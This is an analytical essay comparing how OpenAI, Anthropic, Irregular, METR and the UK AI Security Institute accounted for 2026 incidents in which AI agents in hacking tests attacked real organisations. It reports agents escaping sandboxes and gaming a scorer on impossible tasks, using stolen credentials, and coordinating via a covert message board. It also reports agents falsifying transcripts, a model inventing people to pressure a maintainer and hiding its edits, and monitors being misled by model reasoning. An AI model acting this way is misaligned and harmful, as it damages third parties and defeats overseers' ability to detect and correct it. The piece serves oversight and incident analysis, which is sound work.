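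Each company wrote about what it could see and what suited it. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, argued that suppliers must repair flaws quickly and presented JFrog as an example. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, stressed that nobody had hacked Modal; the agents had used a service that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters on that customer.

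When companies publish separate accounts, readers can compare them and find disagreements that a single jointly approved text might hide. In July, OpenAI described one previously unknown flaw in the package software, but JFrog described several. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) pointed out the mismatch and added that neither company had said which of the newly published CVE records, if any, belonged to the incident. OpenAI's update of 28 July distinguished the flaw that had let the models reach the internet from others found during its review. OpenAI's August report described several Artifactory flaws that agents had used at different times, so JFrog's account of the number of flaws had been more accurate.

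The accounts also differ on what the agents took. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, compiled a post-mortem with input from Hugging Face and several hundred corporate security chiefs. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the Alliance counted three partial datasets extracted from Hugging Face. In its own post-mortem, Hugging Face counted five datasets accessed. The agents may have opened five datasets and copied parts of three, but readers could easily confuse the two figures.

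Hugging Face also changed its text after publication. On 28 July, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quoted a sentence that placed the agents' base on "a third-party provider's infrastructure". On 3 August, the security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quoted a version of the summary that attributed the base to "a user of" such a provider. The new wording fits Modal's insistence that a customer was at fault.

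Another edit weakened the claim, in the version skybrian reposted, that the five datasets held the solutions to the tests. In the version Schneier copied, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to the tests and their solutions. Both edits are improvements because they bring the text closer to what Hugging Face could know. OpenAI's practice of putting dated updates at the top of its post makes it easier for readers to see what is new.

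Outsiders were able to check part of the story with evidence that neither company had supplied. The agents had stored files in public repositories on Hugging Face, and a security firm's monitoring service had copied two of those repositories. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, the firm reports retrieving 510 of 544 files, uploaded over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. OpenAI later dated the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers to about an hour before the earliest of these uploads, which is consistent with the firm's record. But the uploads span less than a tenth of the attack's length, and the check was possible only because the agents had left their files in public.

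### How the story changed

OpenAI published three main versions in writing, with a conference talk between the second and the third.

| | 21 July | 28 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | A combination of models | A combination of models | A collective of agents from separate test runs |
| The unreleased model | "Pre-release" | A research prototype, never meant for release | The same prototype, responsible for most of the attack |
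| Other outside services | None mentioned | Four accounts on four services, unnamed | Modal named, "Organization 1" still unnamed |
| Earliest event | No date | No date | 20 April |
| Warnings before the attack | None mentioned | None mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |

The talk took place on 5 August at Black Hat, a large security conference, where OpenAI had obtained a last-minute slot. Willison turned the video into a written timeline. In the talk, OpenAI said that the agents had been communicating since May. One agent, stuck on a task because of a missing file, had left a note in Artifactory, the package store, asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using the store as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

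In July Hugging Face had described the attacker as a single agent that started from scratch in each short-lived environment, yet somehow rebuilt its tools and carried on. The message board probably explains this, because many agents were working on separate test tasks and each could read what the others had discovered. Hugging Face could not have seen the board, which was inside OpenAI. For anyone running such tests, this means that shutting down one misbehaving agent achieves little if other agents can still read what it posted.

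OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive also moved closer to that of METR's investigators. In August it reported that most of the agents already had the correct answer. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the extra work.

The list of places the agents had reached also kept growing. In its first statement, OpenAI mentioned only its own systems and Hugging Face's. A week later, it reported the four accounts on other services. It said that agents had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. It also mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had entered during other evaluations. A source told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services, and OpenAI named Modal in August.

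The August report also described an earlier episode. On 26 May, seven weeks before Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials to act as Hugging Face users, create a repository and run a small program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

The damage at Hugging Face was also greater than its first notice had suggested. OpenAI reported in August that agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for the company's private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face's early assurance about its published software proved more accurate. Agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change, but the change never reached a released product.

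OpenAI announced on 28 July that it had deactivated the research prototype. But according to the August report, staff found another model from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Warnings that came out in August

The largest change concerned what OpenAI's staff had noticed before the attack. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

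On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory then caused an outage late on 4 July. While restoring service the next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software. The responders took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the message board. Testing restarted on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within a day and had rebuilt the message board by the end of 8 July.

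According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July problem and deciding whether to restart the tests did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company's responders had identified it eight days earlier.

These dates also complicate JFrog's praise of OpenAI. Landman wrote that OpenAI reported the flaws "immediately", which is fair for the flaw that responders found on 5 July. But agents had used an Artifactory flaw to reach the internet on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed the access at about that time. JFrog added in a 5 August update that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. If that event was the July outage, as seems likely, the agents found another way out within about two days of the repair.

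The public learned of the warnings in two steps. OpenAI described the message board and the July outage in its Black Hat talk. The internal team's sighting in May and the alert of 27 June are not in Willison's timeline of that talk, but they appeared in the report three weeks later. Metz and Stone led with the missed chances in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the delay. On 21 July it was two days into an investigation, and the people writing the statement may not have known about an alert that colleagues had dismissed in June. The update of 28 July also left out the July outage, which is harder to explain because OpenAI had opened a formal security incident over it and reported the flaw to a supplier. Someone reading the July texts would have thought the agents' escape surprised the company, but staff had already seen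 agents reach the internet and take over the package software.

The two documents of 26 August differ on how much blame OpenAI accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account that they "should have". With "could", OpenAI concedes only that an earlier response was possible. Anyone suing the company would quote "should have", because it implies that OpenAI was at fault. By then, Schneier had publicly asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under US computer crime law.

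Stopping the single run that caused the June alert might not have protected Hugging Face, because other agents were also learning to use the message board. Keeping the evaluations suspended after 5 July would very probably have protected it, at least while the suspension lasted. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

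Nearly everything the public knows about the May warning comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face could not see it, and METR and Redwood Research examined a period that began on 26 June.

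## METR and Redwood Research: outside investigators inside OpenAI

OpenAI chose 26 June as the start of the period under review and told the investigators that this was the first day an agent had gained administrator access to Artifactory. Checking that claim was outside their remit. The start date excluded the sighting in late May. The period did include the alert of 27 June, but the agreement ruled out any assessment of how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the investigators could not examine why staff had let that test run continue.

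### The agreement

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, a day after METR published a proposal for post-incident investigations of AI agents' behaviour.

Six of the seven agreed questions came from that proposal. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

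The agreement let the outside investigators study how the agents had behaved. It left out other parts of METR's proposal, including whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's planned repairs.

Because of these exclusions, METR could not follow up on one researcher's observation that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training might explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board, and it may have been the inquiry's most useful lead for anyone trying to prevent a similar incident.

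METR used its free model access to read OpenAI's own data, so that access is hard to see as income. But it let OpenAI control how fast the investigators could work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

### Three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit. Cotra recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the work began a week before OpenAI's Black Hat talk, so the public had not yet heard about the message board.

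On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected and part of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board's messages. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a much wider set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could publicly describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling the data would have taken too long.

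On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how much was missing from their transcripts. They took a random sample of messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, finding three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

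OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. The investigators took a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact actions that had posted them. For six more, they found the agent or script that was probably responsible.

OpenAI had built the earlier collection by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a sensible way to start investigating a break-in, but it was poorly suited to showing what hundreds of agents had been doing for the rest of the week. The investigators could not force OpenAI to hand over anything, but they could say publicly that their evidence was incomplete, and that seems to have been enough to get OpenAI to provide more.

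The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

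The incident began because some of the test's tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within four hours they had a method that worked for every task, according to METR. They wrongly expected the scorer to check their methods, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

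OpenAI first said, in its July statement, that the models were after the solutions. The investigators found that this motive was common, but that understanding the scorer was more often the main one. They used AI to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, and 89 wanted either solutions or other agents' transcripts from private datasets. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or transcripts was the main motive for about 30%.

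OpenAI's later move towards this view is not independent confirmation, because OpenAI acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis.

The investigators could also judge how common refusals were. They found that agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds and sometimes worried about the ethics, but rarely changed course. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it", so it should continue. Another refused to take part. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

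At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified command results. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But transcripts are the main evidence in any investigation of this kind, and a developer can no longer assume that its own are accurate. This makes an affected party's logs more valuable, because they provide a separate record of what the agent did.

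The outside investigators added a good deal to OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put their report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. Length proves little by itself, but the investigators used much of their report to explain how they reached each number and where it might be wrong, which lets readers challenge the figures.

### The limits of the evidence

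The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was an awkward choice because Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators estimated that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved and the unreleased prototype for the rest. They had no access to the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

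Safety classifiers initially interfered with the analysis, much as they had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. Sol then produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Greenblatt later wrote on X that such output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

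Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that Sol's write-up might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

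These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators tested their estimate of how complete the transcripts were, and OpenAI repeated an earlier version of that test. Findings that something did not happen are much weaker. An early scan for deception had missed the falsified transcripts, so a later scan that found little effort to deceive humans is only mildly reassuring.

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. The two reports came out on the same day, which could easily be mistaken for an endorsement.

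### Redactions and a candid footnote

The public report is a shortened version of a private one, which quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

OpenAI also removed several figures, including some agents' computing budgets, and some context on how the prototype was trained and used. Removing that context is probably the most harmful redaction, since other developers cannot judge whether they are training something similar.

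In a redaction summary statement at the front of the report, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR had included the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers. The investigators could not honestly have worded the statement this way if OpenAI had cut something important to their conclusions and refused to let them acknowledge the cut. But the statement applies only to their conclusions, which were limited to the agreed questions, so it might not cover a fact about OpenAI's safeguards that is very important to the public.

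OpenAI gave feedback on more than confidential material. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they admit they worried about deterring future invitations and say that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

Any resulting bias would favour OpenAI, so the unflattering findings are still convincing: nearly all the established agents joined the attack, none alerted a human, and some tampered with the record. The comforting findings deserve more doubt, as does praise such as the investigators' remark that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". The subtitle of Cotra's personal post calls the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. The report is much drier, though a joint technical report probably would be anyway.

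Readers can't tell which sentences changed. A list of the edits OpenAI requested, even with the confidential parts blacked out, would have been more useful than a general admission that there were changes.

The restrictions drew wider criticism. The New York Times reported on them, and AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* reposts a passage quoting Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee. Khlaaf argued that if reviewers can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect, they can get it at AI companies. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, accusing it of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry.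 The reader wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that US air crash investigators get.

These comparisons are fair to OpenAI's critics but a little unfair to METR. Air crash investigators have legal powers and do not need an airline's goodwill to investigate the next crash. METR had to be invited, which required some restraint. Accepting that restraint was worthwhile for this incident, because the alternative was OpenAI's account alone. The drawbacks would be greater if a few organisations carried out every such investigation, since each report could then affect their chances of doing the next.

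### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI soon promised outside evaluators longer-term access than a six-day visit. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

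Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked.

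Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exclusions. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal after an incident, because companies often investigate through their lawyers, as OpenAI did when it brought in CrowdStrike.

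OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked them to a White House accord under which it had agreed to independent assessments. The terms differ between the four. Apollo's are the most detailed and the easiest to compare with the other two arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
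|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people, with no end date reported | Six people, four months |
| Contact with staff | Nine researchers, on request | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told about substantive talks with others |
| Right to publish | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, after any redactions |
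| What the company may redact | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | Wording agreed with OpenAI, plus a summary statement | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Delay | No formal right reported; appeared the same day as OpenAI's report | No right reported | OpenAI may request one |

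The right to request a delay comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A timetable can also slip without such a right, as it did in the August investigation. The investigators submitted their first draft on 1 August and published on 26 August, after several rounds of comments and redactions. Much of that time went on obtaining better data, so the wait improved the report.

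Anthropic's biggest concession was to set the categories for redaction in advance. After an embarrassing incident, a company will be tempted to claim that the embarrassing details are confidential, and a list written beforehand makes that harder. METR can also say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

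Anthropic reserves these rights for evaluators it already trusts. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier therefore has a reason to please the company it evaluates, the same problem METR's footnote described in August.

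The rule on publishing what OpenAI employees say could cause more trouble than the redactions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions in passing that colleagues dismissed an alert weeks before a break-in. If Apollo finds no supporting document and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

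None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where such remarks are likely to appear. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained about this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

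OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, pointed out the footnote. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme's existence and the choice of assessors, but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee who could talk freely only to listed colleagues would not consider this normal access.

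The two programmes would also work differently after another break-in. Anthropic's terms explicitly allow METR to publish its own assessments of incidents, and METR's staff are already on site. OpenAI's four assessors are assigned to examine training, safety tests and monitoring. Apollo will check whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use and could find an incident that way, but nobody has a standing assignment to investigate one, so OpenAI would probably have to negotiate dates and questions again, as it did in July.

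## Anthropic, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute: accounts by developers and their testers

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day it knew that its models had broken into three outside organisations. OpenAI had found its agents because an alarm went off, but Anthropic began its search without an alarm or a complaint from a victim.

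### Searching old test runs

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff found six runs that led to break-ins and grouped them into three incidents, the earliest in April.

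Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

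Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day the review began and sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

An investigation that starts with an alert traces events outward from it, as OpenAI's did from its package store to Hugging Face. It can be quick, but it finds nothing in runs that never triggered an alert. A search through old runs checks every stored record, so it can uncover break-ins that neither side noticed. It also shows how rare they are, in this case about one run in 23,500. But the warning comes late, and one organisation attacked in April heard nothing until the end of July.

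The result also depends on how well staff design the search. In its follow-up assessment of 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its first search had skipped a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August, while gathering records METR had requested for a planned investigation, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence about incidents resembling the known four, but weaker evidence about anything Claude might misread. Anthropic had reason to worry about misreading, because new monitors it tested had missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitors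 read the model's written reasoning, which led them to treat the targets as simulated.

Anthropic's incident total depends on how thoroughly it searched as well as on how its models behaved. A developer with a lower total may have searched less, and one that has never searched can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents. Readers can compare developers only if each publishes what it searched, how, and over what period. Anthropic published this and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

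### Whose test it was

Irregular built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The Tel Aviv company, formerly called Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and wrote that either could have caught it by checking the connection beforehand or watching the runs live. It also committed to making repairs as if the responsibility were its own. That is the right approach, because only the developer can refuse to hand over a model until the contractor's network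 is safe. By September, Anthropic had set security requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic alerted the contractor Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August in a notice covering two incidents at outside testers. In Irregular's test, an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute and did not involve Irregular.

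A day later, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for letting the company's Muse Spark model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in another company's systems, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Irregular was also the contractor for one of OpenAI's two incidents and all of Anthropic's, and Google later confirmed that its Gemini incidents had happened in an Irregular test too (Willison, 2026).

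Some of these incidents probably had the same victim. Irregular later wrote that models from "a few" of its customers had targeted the one real domain whose name it had accidentally used. One little-known organisation seems to have been attacked, without its consent, by several competing companies' models.

One advantage of sharing a tester is that the tester knows who else used the faulty environment. Outsiders could not get that information. Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether any other customers were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

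### Irregular's post and its critics

Irregular waited for its customers to publish first and released its own account in mid-August. *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on the shared company name. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a production database. Irregular wrote that the instructions gave the model the internal addresses where it should look for the target. Anthropic had said only that its prompt set no limits on where to look. These statements are compatible because telling a model where its target is doesn't forbid it to go elsewhere. Irregular's version helps explain why the great majority of runs stayed inside the simulation.

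The rest of the post is less helpful. Irregular wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the public disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents used a different scenario, and its descriptions support this. Irregular gave no specifics about the malicious package or the 9,000 scanned targets. It also called the internet access unintentional but argued that controlled access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. Readers therefore cannot easily tell what access it had meant to allow.

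Security specialists sharply criticized Irregular in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that several incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also pointed out that Irregular had given three explanations for the name clash: a human oversight, a domain too obscure for its checks to catch, and the risk that somebody later registers a matching domain. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought that companies should work out how to monitor such tests before selling them.

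The Record was unfair to report that Irregular had not said whether affected third parties had been notified, because Irregular's post states twice that they had. The post doesn't give a date or make clear who notified them. Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, which would explain some of its vagueness but not why it gave no count of its own.

The Record compared the post unfavourably with a report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published on 4 August. Comparing both with Anthropic's account makes the contrast easy to see.

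| | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August | Irregular, mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models responsible | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an unreleased research model | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | None named |
| Count | Three incidents in six of 141,006 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | "A handful" of cases |
| When it happened | From April | 25–28 July | No dates |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
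| Outside review | In talks with METR | Intended, with METR | None announced |

### The UK institute's incident

AISI tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In late July it was testing seven models on two practice networks. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' classifiers.

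On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. That was an impressively fast response, but the agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July, and AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

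Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

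The agents also helped one another. Mythos 5 left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found these messages. OpenAI reported in its notice that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that "another lab's agent" had left in public. OpenAI did not name the lab, but readers who also have AISI's report can work out that it was Anthropic. Neither company would have seen its agent interact with the other's in this way in its own tests.

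AISI accepted a good deal of blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that the task had no permitted solution. But it said agents had also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which helped it clean up and contact the users involved. AISI relies on developers to lend it their models, but it was slow to tell OpenAI, which heard from it on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication.

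### Two analyses in October

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of Mythos 5's behaviour. Kumari describes them as a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, but AISI (2026) says Anthropic did its analysis independently. Two separate studies are more useful to readers, since each can expose mistakes in the other, but they are not independent evidence of what happened in July, because AISI ran and recorded the test.

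In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated the test in simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. They rewrote the summary several times to make it clearer that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 often attacked in the same situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

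Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, but never for believing that they were real, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI called this motivated reasoning. A model that was merely confused should sometimes have made the opposite mistake.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a chosen point in the July transcript and let it continue. Kumari reports that the model began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe overreach and dishonesty. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, and neither tried to excuse it.

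Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic credits improved training, while AISI points to the newer models' greater tendency to notice that they are being tested. If AISI is right, some of the improvement could disappear on a real system. Anthropic had warned in September that results from its own simulations might not carry over to the real world. The dispute is hard to settle with more simulations, since a model that recognises simulations could pass those too.

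The two also differ on monitoring. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, while AISI warned that monitoring could be harder when models reason their way into an attack. Anthropic's September result, in which Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, supports AISI's warning, though Anthropic's classifiers and live monitors may well be good enough to justify its confidence.

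### Was it an operational failure?

On 30 July Anthropic had described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and equipment used to run a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself does things its developer doesn't want. The distinction matters because such behaviour could appear wherever the model is used, whereas a badly configured test environment is a problem for the companies that use that environment.

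Anthropic had a reasonable case, because Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access and its task was to break into something. In September, Anthropic still believed that sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents. Irregular went further, writing that the name clash showed nothing notable about any particular model, since most advanced models could easily have exploited the website.

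But the argument depended on what the models had believed, and Anthropic's evidence for that was mostly what the models had written. Some of that evidence looked doubtful even in July. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026. The Record questioned Irregular's claim that no sophisticated action had taken place, since Anthropic had said the model went to "extensive lengths".

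Anthropic largely abandoned the argument on 9 September. Staff had replayed Mythos 5's run from various points, changing the evidence it was given. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same computer output without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

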